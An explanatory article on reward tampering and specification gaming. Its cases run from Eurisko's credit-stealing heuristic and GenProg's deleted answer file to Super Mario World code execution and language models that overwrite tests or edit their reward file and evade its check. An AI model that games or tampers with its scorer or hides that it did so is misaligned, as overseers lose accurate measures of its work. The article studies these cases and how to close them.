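# How AI agents change their own scores through interface flaws, and how designers close those routes

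## What connects an agent's actions to its score

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the result and acts again. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a second program gives each stretch of behaviour a number, called the reward, and a training procedure then changes the agent to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. Engineers also use scores to test finished agents. In both cases, the number is meant to measure success at a task. But agents have occasionally raised the number without doing the task, by altering the program that computes it, the information that program reads, or the stored result. Known cases date back to the early 1980s and now include language models that write and run code.

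### From action to number

An agent outputs a signal, such as a joystick position, a line of text or a request to a tool. The *action interface* is the whole set of commands, tools or signals through which an agent can affect anything outside itself. It turns the agent's output into a change in some program's state, such as a game character's position or a file's content. The *scorer*, which can be a program, a person or another model, then reads part of that state and returns a number. A variable stores the number until the training procedure or the test report reads it.

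Textbooks usually say that reward comes from "the environment" without specifying which part of the environment produces it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a board game's score "must be computed somewhere", such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists parts that an agent might be able to reach, including the human feedback used to train a learned scorer, the observations the scorer judges, the scorer's code, and the machine register that holds the result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the oversight to theories that treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. A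 real agent is part of the world it acts on, so its interactions with that world are not limited to such well-defined channels. This is true of an agent that runs on the same computer as its scorer, even if its designer's diagram shows the two as separate.

A *utility function* is the rule by which an agent ranks outcomes when choosing actions. For an idealised reinforcement learner, it is the expected sum of future rewards. (A trained agent may choose by some other rule, one that only correlated with high reward during training.) *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) expresses the reward as $R(S; \Theta)$, where $S$ is the state of the world and $\Theta$ is the set of parameters that fix the scoring rule, such as how many points a clean floor tile earns. The rule the designer wants is the *intended reward function*, $R(S;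 \Theta_*)$, and the rule running at time $t$ is the *implemented reward function*, $R(S; \Theta_t)$.

The running rule $\Theta_t$ has a time subscript because it is stored somewhere and can change, so $\Theta_{t+1}$ may depend on what the agent did at time $t$. An agent that maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ can therefore raise its total by improving $S$, as intended, or by altering $\Theta$. It may also be able to raise its total by falsifying the observation of $S$ that the scorer uses, such as a camera image or a log file, since a scorer rarely has access to $S$ itself.

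### Three flaws that join the agent to the scorer

Every scorer depends on assumptions, such as that its own code is unchanged or that the log it reads is accurate. The *trust boundary* separates what the agent can influence from what the scorer relies on as true. Problems arise when the designer is wrong about where this boundary lies and the agent can reach an *exposed internal function*, a part of the surrounding program that the designer did not intend the agent to call or change.

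An agent can change its own score through a command that does more than its designer intended. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that steps into the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on reports the maximum. The robot is allowed to walk, and the flaw is that walking can affect the sensor. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes such a flaw deliberately. One tile of a small grid lets an agent that visits it replace every reward with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about 10<sup>16</sup>.

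Another fault lies in how a program handles an argument, the text or number that accompanies a command. If the program passes that text to an interpreter, or copies it into memory without checking its length, the text can change what the program does. In a buffer overflow, for example, an input too long for the memory set aside for it spills into adjacent memory. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. To the agent, they note, the overflow is just part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy.

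The agent and the scorer may also share memory, files or a running process, so the agent can change its score with ordinary commands. For example, if the scorer is a file and the agent has permission to write files, it can overwrite the scorer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that coding models trained by reinforcement learning have done this kind of thing. They overwrote the tests that check their programs, replaced scoring functions, deleted checks and ended programs early to obtain a pass. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues could fairly write that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that is no longer true.

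These flaws often work together. An unchecked argument lets the agent run code, and that code can change the score because they share memory. If the memory were not shared, the same argument could still break the program but could not set the score.

### Gaming and tampering

An agent can also collect an undeserved score without any interface flaw. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, returning just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Everitt and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that its true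 reward, judged by the designers' intent, was 0 because it made no progress and lost every race.

That is *reward gaming*, which means exploiting a badly chosen scoring rule without changing the scoring process. The boat only steered, and the scorer added up points as the rule specified. $R(S; \Theta_t)$ never changed, but it had differed from $R(S; \Theta_*)$ from the start.

*Reward tampering* changes the scoring process. One form alters the scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write its own, and replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. The other form, *input tampering*, falsifies the scorer's input without changing the rule. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops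 driving.

The distinction between gaming and tampering matters in practice because they need different repairs. Leike and colleagues argue that a better reward model would in principle cure gaming, whereas tampering may require more secure software and hardware around the model. Even a flawless scoring rule does not protect the score if the agent can overwrite the register that holds it. Better security would not have fixed the boat's case, because the rule itself rewarded the wrong behavior.

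Gaming a reward rule and tampering with its inputs can be hard to tell apart. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses the example of an AI that fakes the measurements of a diamond in a vault. The same act counts as gaming if the written rule rewards the appearance of a diamond, and as input tampering if it rewards an actual diamond. Everitt and colleagues accept this overlap and count input tampering as a type of gaming. They also note that nobody can identify tampering with the rule itself from an environment's dynamics alone. It also depends on which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what the designer assumed the agent would leave alone.

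*Specification gaming* means meeting the letter of an objective, by any route, while missing its purpose. It is broader than reward tampering, which *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats as an advanced form of it. "Reward hacking" is about as broad, which makes statistics about it hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates on one tool-use benchmark of 0.6 percent for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for a variant with further reinforcement learning, but neither figure measures how often a model rewrote its scorer. The paper warns against pooling distinct mechanisms into a single rate.

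The use of "wireheading" is even less consistent. The word goes back to 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre kept stimulating themselves and neglected food. Amodei and colleagues use it for an agent that physically replaces the objective function. Demski and Garrabrant apply it to an agent that seizes the button its programmers use to give reward. *AIXIjs* also includes control of the sensors. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) extends the term to any manipulation of the measurement process and classes it as a subset of reward hacking.

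### A cleaning robot that shares an interpreter with its score

A small programming shortcut can connect an agent's actions to its score. In a made-up example, a language model steers a robot through a simulated room with ten dirty tiles by sending one line of text per step. To avoid writing a parser, the programmer has the simulator pass each line to a general-purpose interpreter in which "move" and "sweep" are defined as functions. The same interpreter holds the variable that stores the reward, which is one point for each tile the robot cleans.

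In a moderately successful run, the robot cleans six tiles and scores 6. In another run, the model writes a line that it may have meant as a progress note, but the interpreter reads it as an assignment and sets the reward variable to 1,000. The room is as dirty as before, so the intended reward is 0. Nothing checked the argument, and the score was stored in shared memory, so this run involves two of the three flaws. The robot changed the stored result, not the rule or its input. The 2021 paper classes tampering with a reward program's output with tampering with its code, which makes sense because the effect is the same as that of a rule that returns 1,000 in every state.

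Now let training act on this. A common method runs the same task several times and compares the runs with one another. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, give the formula: the *advantage* of run $i$ is $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the behaviour in runs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a group of eight, in which seven honest runs score 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The eighth varies:

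| What the eighth run does | Its advantage | Advantage of the best honest run (8) | Advantage of the worst honest run (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans six tiles | 0 | +1.79 | −1.79 |
| Overwrites its score with 1,000 | +2.65 | −0.37 | −0.38 |
| Overwrites its score, but a cap holds it to 10 | +2.02 | +0.87 | −1.44 |

In the second row, training discourages the robot's best cleaning almost as strongly as its worst, so the robot learns little about how to clean well. Capping the reward, one of the remedies Amodei and colleagues consider, helps it learn some of this, but training still strengthens overwriting more than any other behaviour.

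An accident that is very rare at first can still become the robot's usual behavior. Suppose the overwriting line appears in one run in 1,000, and each update on a group containing such a run triples its odds (an arbitrary figure). The line first appears after about 125 groups on average. Its odds then rise from 1:999 to 3:999, then 9:999, and it tends to recur sooner each time. After seven such updates the odds are 2,187:999, which means the line appears in more than two-thirds of runs. Reaching that point takes fewer than 70 groups on average after the first appearance. This can happen without the robot planning or intending it. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent that has found an easy hack will not be inclined to stop.

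In real training runs, Wu and Tang gave two small language models write access to the function that tested their programs, and told them nothing about using it. A program that compiled earned 0.5, and one that passed every test earned 3 more. Unlike the rare accident in the example, attempts to rewrite the tests were frequent from the first training step. They rarely succeeded, because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' own programs failed. From about step 10 the models went back to solving problems, with modest results, and after about step 25 they returned to the tests and replaced them with ones that checked nothing. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini, the better solver of the two, earned enough by solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests.

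Africa and Ting had two models grade their own answers and used the grades as the reward. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05; with an outside scorer, both were about 0.20. They explain that if an action available in every state always gives a reward of 1, and honest work gives at most $r < 1$, then the action beats honest work by at least $1 - r$, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Inflating grades need not stop a model from doing the task, though. Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic and still got three quarters of the answers right.

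### Three ways to respond

The designer of the cleaning robot can ask it, or train it, to leave the reward variable alone. This depends entirely on the agent's cooperation, and the evidence for relying on it is not encouraging. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in a gridworld version of the boat race, where the agent sees one reward and a hidden one measures real progress. Without a stated goal, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06. Telling it to complete laps raised the score to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that a sibling model trained to reason at length reached with no stated goal. This evidence is indirect, because the instruction named the task but forbade nothing, and the race lets an agent game the reward but not tamper with it. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between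 visible and hidden scores widened.

The designer can also use *isolation*, which means running the scorer where the agent cannot read or change it. For example, the robot's text goes to a parser that accepts only "move" and "sweep", and a separate process counts the tiles. This is a *cooperation-independent closure*, a measure that still works when the agent looks for a way around it. Wu and Tang propose a training penalty on signs of shortcut-taking inside the model, but concede that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler. Isolation has to be well engineered to work, and security design rules can help with that. Amodei and colleagues do not expect such engineering to catch every bug, and Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will hold indefinitely as agents grow more capable.

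The last option is to remove the reason to tamper. An agent that plans ahead can judge each plan by the scoring rule in force now, $R(S; \Theta_k)$ with $k$ fixed at the moment of choice, instead of by the number the variable will hold later. Under the present rule, a plan to write 1,000 into the variable is worth 0 because it leaves the room dirty, while a plan to clean six tiles is worth 6. The formal analysis of incentives sets out the assumptions under which this works. The method does not depend on the agent's restraint, because the agent gains nothing by tampering. But it leaves the route to the variable open, and it protects the score only if the agent chooses by the present rule. The robot that stumbled on its reward variable did not choose this way; training strengthened whatever behavior had come before a large number in that variable.

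## Early programs that changed their own scores: Eurisko and evolved software

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a successor to an earlier program, AM. AM had started from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers using a few hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb that pair a condition with an action. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a magazine-style account based partly on interviews with Lenat, the share of AM's new concepts that were good later fell from 62.5 percent to under 10. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes this decline to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had newly entered. Lenat meant Eurisko to find such heuristics, which required it to be able to work on its own rules.

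### Rules as data, with a worth attached

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stored all its knowledge as *units*, records made up of named slots. Heuristics, weapons in a war game and operations on sets were all units. Because all units had the same form, a heuristic could inspect and rewrite another heuristic as easily as it could a mathematical concept.

One slot, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1,000. The unit for an energy gun, for example, started at 500 and dropped to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to the gun. A heuristic's worth affected what Eurisko did next, because the program preferred the heuristic with the higher worth when other considerations were equal. Another slot, MyCreator, named the person or heuristic that made the unit.

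Eurisko routinely edited its own rules. In one run, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise any operator with such a record. Eurisko copied H12 and changed an "and" in the copy's condition to "or". The new condition was met far more often, but the copy was never actually relevant, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics against making that kind of change. It permanently kept one of them and a variant of another.

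Edits like this had mostly failed in earlier versions, where each heuristic consisted of two long blocks of code. Lenat split the blocks into many specialised slots, and as the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the edits began to produce useful rules. The change presumably also made it easier to produce harmful rules that still ran. Eurisko could even modify the loop that chose what to work on, which was itself a set of units, though Lenat reports that its attempts always led to bugs.

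### The rule that signed other rules' work

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made the rule so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever a new conjecture with high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's discoverers. Lenat does not give the formula for worth, but credit for good conjectures evidently raised it.

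The action interface here was a heuristic's action part, which could do nearly anything to the program's memory. The exposed value was the record of which heuristic had made each discovery. H59 falsified that record without changing the crediting rule that used it, so this was input tampering.

This was hard to stop because any safeguard would itself be code, and the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early instance of what designers now call a protected kernel. He does not list what it contained. Protecting the credit calculation alone would not have been enough, because H59 never touched it. The protected code would also have had to write the discoverers' names itself, or check each name against a reliable record of which heuristic had produced the conjecture.

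Eurisko's access to itself also caused problems unrelated to raising scores. One heuristic called for deleting every machine-written heuristic. It was machine-written itself and happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted. While working on Lisp, the language it was written in, Eurisko arrived at the concept of atoms, Lisp's basic symbols. It could then overwrite part of the atoms' internal data and wreck the environment it was running in. Lenat found this hard to prevent too.

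Eurisko also exploited loopholes in the rules of the war game Traveller. Fleets that Lenat designed with it won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely through these loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before. The organisers could stop such tricks by changing the rules, and they did make changes, such as banning repairs to damaged ships. Lenat did not mind the loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament, not learn about naval warfare. H59, by contrast, defeated Lenat's own purpose, and changing how much a discovery was worth would not have stopped it from putting its name on other rules' discoveries.

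The evidence for H59 is thin. Lenat's first-hand account is one paragraph long. Johnson tells what is plainly the same story without giving the rule's number, and adds that the rule picked out the concepts with the highest worth and wrote its own name in their MyCreator slots. That detail fits Lenat's description of the slot but appears only in Johnson's retelling. Outsiders could not check either version for decades, because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the pseudonymous programmer White_Flame reports finding it in a public archive of Stanford's old files in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since got Eurisko running with almost no changes. Somebody could now look for H59 or try to reproduce it, though White_Flame does not mention the rule.

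### Three cases from digital evolution

In Eurisko, heuristics guided the changes to other heuristics, whereas digital evolution can work with random changes. The computer keeps a population of candidate programs or designs, copies them with small random alterations, and makes more copies of those that score well. The score comes from a *fitness function*, which for a walking robot might measure the distance covered before a fall.

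*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from this field. The editors asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, chose from 90 submissions, and made the contributors of the chosen stories co-authors. The accounts are therefore first-hand, but some were given about twenty years after the event. The editors were also looking for "greatest hits", so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often.

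**The missing answer file.** GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it. A user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, and altered copies that pass more tests leave more offspring. In one experiment, the test compared a candidate's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. After some generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but inspection showed that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the file when it ran, and the test counted a missing file as a perfect match. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers and a co-author of the collection, had already reported the trick in 2013.

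The action interface was everything a running program could do on that computer, including deleting files. The exposed value was the answer file. This was reward tampering, but which form is debatable. The file defines what counts as correct, so deleting it arguably changed the scoring rule. If the comparison program is considered the rule, though, the file is an input. The repair is much the same either way. The test has to fail when the answers are missing, and the candidates have to run without permission to delete them. The failure check alone would stop this trick, but a candidate that replaced the answers with its own output would still pass. Modern coding agents have the same opportunity when they can edit their tests.

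GenProg also gamed a test without changing it. Its task was to repair a sorting program, and the test checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's version returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. File permissions would not prevent this. The test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unbounded board. One entry was an evolved neural network. According to Lehman and colleagues, the network output the coordinates of each move in an encoding that allowed enormous values. Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many games because their opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which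 forfeited the game.

If an opponent stores every square of a square board at one byte each, a move 1,000 squares from the centre in both directions requires a grid about 2,000 squares on a side, or 4 megabytes. A move 1,000,000 squares out requires 4 terabytes, far more memory than any computer in that classroom had.

The interface had a flaw because it did not limit the size of a coordinate. This exposed the opponents' memory but did not affect the scorer. The tournament's rules counted a crash as a loss, so the winner's score was correct. That makes this case gaming, even though it looks more like a software attack than anything H59 did. The anecdote appears to be the earliest published account, and its co-authors include Risto Miikkulainen and David Moriarty, who had worked on the evolutionary method behind the entry. Limiting the size of coordinates would close the route, as would using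 opponents that store only the occupied squares or adding a tournament rule that a crash voids the game.

Robert Feldt, also a co-author of the collection, published the remaining experiment in 1998. He evolved controllers for a system that stops a landing aircraft with a cable. A simulator calculated the forces on the aircraft, and gentler stops earned better scores. Some controllers braked so violently that the calculated force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store and rolled over to zero. The scoring program therefore registered no strain on the aircraft and gave the landing a perfect score. A real landing of that kind would have destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

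This is a *numerical overflow*, which, unlike a buffer overflow, corrupts only the number itself. To take an example that is not Feldt's, a counter with 16 binary digits can hold values from 0 to 65,535. Adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0, and a true value of 65,540 is stored as 4.

The controller could only set the brakes, but by doing so it affected the simulator's force calculation. This case is harder to classify than the others, though it fits input tampering better than gaming. The rule that less force is better was sound, and the controller caused a false reading to reach it. One could still call it gaming, because the controller gave ordinary commands and the force was zero in the only world it had. The repair supports classifying it as input tampering, because the scoring rule can stay as it is. The simulator needs either a larger number format or a check that rejects any run in which a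 value goes out of range.

### Why no intent was needed

None of these programs understood what its score was for. H59 came closest because it responded to the worth of other units, but it could test whether a number was high without understanding why somebody had recorded it. The landing controllers did not represent their score at all. They set brakes, some settings produced a zero in the simulator, and the computer made more copies of the controllers that had used those settings. As Lehman and colleagues note, evolution has no foresight or intentions. It needs only copying, variation and differences in success, and false scores can create those differences just as well as true ones.

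Even selection mattered little in the answer-file case. After one candidate accidentally deleted the file, the test gave perfect scores to the other candidates too, however broken they were, so the one that had deleted it gained no lasting advantage. In the cleaning-robot example, by contrast, overwriting spread because only the runs that did it scored so high.

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks much more like deceit. In another of the collected anecdotes, an experimenter wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. The system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced too quickly there. Organisms evolved that responded to cues in the test environment by slowing their reproduction, then sped up again outside. After the experimenter removed the cues, organisms evolved that slowed their reproduction at random, so some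 passed the test by luck. This required no intent to hide anything, because the test removed the organisms that reproduced quickly during it and left those that didn't.

Blind search readily finds flaws that a small random change can reach and that raise the score immediately, as all of these did. It is much less likely to find a route that takes several changes, each useless without the others. If a route takes three such changes, and each appears independently in one candidate in 1,000, all three appear together in one candidate in a billion. An agent that can read the scorer's code and plan doesn't rely on chance to combine them, so a system that has withstood years of evolutionary search may still be easy for such an agent to break.

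Because these programs had no intent, designers also had fewer ways to fix the problem. An evolved landing controller could not follow instructions, and Lenat telling H59 to stop would have had no effect. Training the programs to behave would have meant more selection by the same faulty score. Designers could only change the surrounding software or correct the score.

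## Super Mario World: running code through the controller

Nintendo released the platform game *Super Mario World* for its Super Nintendo console in 1990. The player steers Mario with a controller that has twelve buttons, counting the four directions. In 2013 and 2014, human players, not a learning agent, showed that these buttons are enough to load a new program into the console and run it.

### From a misplaced object to a running program

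The discovery came out of tool-assisted speedrunning, a hobby in which people play games in an *emulator*. This is a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. The player advances the game one frame (a sixtieth of a second) at a time, rewinds after every mistake, and ends up with a file that lists the buttons held down in each frame. *Submission #3957* (Masterjun, 2013) presents a file that reaches the closing credits of *Super Mario World* in under 100 seconds, after 45,875 re-recordings.

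The route starts with *sprites*, the game's moving objects, such as enemies, shells and the dinosaur Yoshi. Each kind of sprite has a number, which the game uses to look up the memory address where the code for that kind begins. The processor then jumps to that address. Masterjun exploits a glitch in how Yoshi holds things in his mouth to create a sprite with the number 250, which matches no real sprite. The game looks it up anyway and gets a meaningless address, which happens to lie in the table the console uses to determine where to draw each object.

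Memory is a row of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and the processor treats whatever bytes it lands on as instructions, including the data in that table. Each piece of an object takes up four bytes in the table, for its horizontal position, its vertical position, the number of its picture and its display properties. Moving an object changes the first two, so a player can write part of an instruction by putting an object in the right place.

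Masterjun mainly needed one instruction, a jump to the address where the console keeps the current state of the controllers. It takes three bytes, one meaning "jump" and two giving the address. The P-Switch, an item Mario can carry, has a picture number that matches the last of these bytes, and its position on the screen supplies the other two. Masterjun spends much of the run arranging the table so that the processor reaches the P-Switch's bytes safely. For example, he creates five Yoshis to fill places in the table and later has to sacrifice four of them.

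After the jump, the processor runs the button presses as a program. Each controller supplies two bytes per frame, so the four that Masterjun used supplied eight. The program needed eleven, so Masterjun had to make the processor wait for the next frame's buttons. The program changed only two values in memory, one of which records what mode the game is in, and the credits rolled.

This is *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to make a machine run instructions of one's choosing. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) used it to do more than end the game. The first 100 seconds or so are the same, but the button presses then load versions of the older games Pong and Snake. A playback device stood in for eight controllers and delivered 48 bytes per frame, or about 2,900 bytes a second. The device did this live on a real console at the speedrunning event Awesome Games Done Quick, using a cartridge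 that Hackaday (2014) describes as unmodified. *Submission #4315* (Masterjun, 2014) describes a later run, in May 2014, that reached the credits in under 42 seconds.

All of this depended on an emulator or a playback device, but in 2016 a player called SethBling did something similar by hand. He told Fortune (2016) that he had put 331 bytes of instructions into the console's memory, enough for a simple version of the phone game Flappy Bird. According to Popular Science's *Super Mario and Flappy Bird Hacked Together Into One Game*, he used Mario's coordinates to write them, on an unmodified console with buttons held down on a few extra controllers.

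### What the buttons could reach

In ordinary play, a player can raise the score only by collecting coins, defeating enemies and finishing levels. Once the processor is running the player's code, the same buttons can change any value in the console's working memory, including the score, even though the designers never gave players a way to change it directly. The game normally shows its credits to players who have finished it, but in the first run Masterjun reached them by writing two values.

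Everitt and colleagues list the *Super Mario* bug among their examples of tampering with the reward function, but mark it "partially real". The bug exists and people have used it. The agent that uses it to maximise its score is hypothetical. They see no principled reason why a future learning system could not find such a route, since people can see how it would lead to reward. (Whether the system would have any reason to take the route is a question for the theory of incentives.)

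Their classification fits if the game counts as the scorer. But in most training set-ups, a separate program reads the score from the game's memory and turns it into reward. An agent that rewrote the score in memory would tamper with that program's input, but it could not alter the program itself unless the emulator also had a flaw.

A learner that starts from random button presses would almost certainly never find Masterjun's route. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) works through a much easier case. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player must complete five manoeuvres to reach a key and earn the first reward. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each manoeuvre, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Masterjun's route has far more steps, and the score doesn't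 track progress along it.

### Bugs that learning agents did find

The bugs that learning agents have found in games were much easier to reach. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an *evolution strategy* to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In each generation it made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let them play, and built the next network from a weighted average of the 50 best.

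One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. One network completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The network could not do this reliably, and it scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. Chrabaszcz and his colleagues did not know why the bug occurred. Another network gamed the score without exploiting any obvious bug. It repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge, which cost a life but earned enough points to win the life back.

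BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human was believed to have found these tricks, but players on the AtariAge forum disagreed. In a thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player remembered encountering the blinking cubes many times, and another said he had posted a video of himself triggering them on his own console. Memories shared after a news story are weak evidence, but if the video shows what he says, the bug is in the game, not the emulator.

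Whether the bug affected the scoring mechanism itself depends on its cause, and the best available explanation is untested. In another thread, started by LS650 (2018), a player called ChildOfCv suggested in 2020 that the game stores the countdown for the end-of-level bonus directly after a list of enemies' horizontal positions. If the snake that chases Q\*bert ends up one row too low, the game would write the snake's position over the countdown, which would then never reach zero, so the level would never end. If this is correct, the bug closely resembles Masterjun's, because an object's position serves an unintended purpose. It would also count as input tampering, since the rule for awarding the bonus would use a false countdown.

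The best-known case from Montezuma's Revenge is probably not an emulator flaw, though people often describe it as one. Salimans and Chen trained an agent from a single recorded game. The agent started near the end of the recording, and the starting point moved back whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the recorded score. It eventually scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. In the notes published with the code, OpenAI wrote that the agent learned to "exploit a flaw in the emulator" to make a key reappear. In the paper, Salimans and Chen call this a feature of the game that they had not known about: the key comes back after enough time has passed. The paper's explanation is more specific and seems more likely to be right.

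Other agents did find real bugs in the game. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a method that remembers promising situations and returns to them before exploring further. The method found the "treasure room curse", a bug that lets the player stay in a room full of treasure and keep collecting it. The bug broke the game's rules but did not change the scoring, since each treasure earned its usual points.

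The scoring did have a flaw, but it worked against the agent. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the game's score rolls over when it passes one million, and that the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, recorded the drop as a reward of about minus one million. No earlier agent had scored high enough to reveal the problem. After the researchers fixed it, Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million. The paper also describes a bug in the same software that keeps a player on its last life from reaching the next level, which lowered the agent's score too. The original game doesn't have this bug, so it seems to be a flaw in the emulation.

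### What patches, checks and safer languages close

A list of allowed actions specifies what an agent can send to a program. It limits what the agent can bring about only if the program handles every sequence of those actions as intended, and nobody can test them all. A single controller with twelve buttons allows up to 4,096 combinations per frame, or more than 10<sup>21,652</sup> possible sequences over the 5,994 frames of Masterjun's first run.

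Even without errors, the number of actions is a poor measure of their effects. Amodei and colleagues discuss *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit. The designer of such a button would know what it did, whereas Nintendo's programmers presumably did not know that putting a P-Switch in a certain spot could matter.

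Patching closes only the routes that somebody has already found. A check that the sprite number belongs to a real sprite would have stopped Masterjun, but SethBling's procedure, as Hackaday (2016) outlines it, begins with a different glitch, in how the game counts power-ups. New versions also bring new errors. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario World glitches* marks one glitch as fixed in a later port of the game, but refers readers to others that exist only in the port. Bugs also keep turning up in old programs. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented one in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that researchers had by then used as a test for about a decade. An agent carrying a key could jump from a rope to a certain platform, where the game took the key and gave a reward. The researchers responded with a filter for that bug alone, which recognises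 the situation from the screen image and ends any attempt that collects the reward.

Checking the player's input would have given only limited protection. Masterjun's final frames contain signals that nobody could produce on a standard controller, such as up and down pressed together, and a console that refused them would have rejected that file. It would not have stopped SethBling, who did everything by hand. The game needed a check at the point where it looked up the sprite number. That number came from the game's own code, inside the trust boundary that the programmers had drawn at the controller port, so they had no obvious reason to distrust it, even though a player could influence it.

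Designers can also remove an action. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, which describes the Arcade Learning Environment, separates the command that restarts an episode from the console's own reset switch, so an agent cannot restart the game by pressing buttons. This is a sound measure, but it works only if the designer knows the function exists.

Memory-safe languages guard against a whole class of errors. They check every table lookup and stop the program if it falls outside the table, and they don't let a program jump into its own data. Either rule would have blocked Masterjun's route, and the first would have prevented the Q\*bert bug if ChildOfCv is right about its cause. But stopping the program can also do harm. In the noughts-and-crosses tournament, a crash gave the win to the evolved player. The protection also depends on the software that runs the language being free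 of such errors.

Memory safety does not stop permitted operations from producing a result the designer did not want. The treasure room curse could exist in any language. So could the rollover in Montezuma's Revenge, since several memory-safe languages let whole numbers wrap around without warning. GenProg's candidate deleted the answer file with an ordinary command, which a safer language would also have carried out.

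## Language models that could edit their own reward

The game-playing agents could only press buttons, so they got close to the code that computed their score only when they stumbled on a bug. A language model with a command line can read and rewrite the file that computes its score. In 2024, a team led by Carson Denison at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model would do this after learning milder ways to cheat.

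### From flattery to the reward file

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the study, describes a sequence of training environments that each let the model cheat. The earliest rewarded the model for echoing the user's political views. In a later one, the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look complete. Models trained in one environment sometimes cheated in the next before being trained on it.

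The researchers used the last environment only for testing. They told the model that it was in training, gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning, and asked how many training episodes had taken place. The folder it could search did not contain the answer. It held a short program labelled as the reward function, which returned −10 for any input, and a second program that checked whether the first still returned −10.

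In 32,768 trials, the model edited the reward 45 times, or about once in 730. In seven of those trials it also got past the check, which Anthropic counts as covering its tracks. A control model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. If its true rate were as high as 3 in 100,000, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

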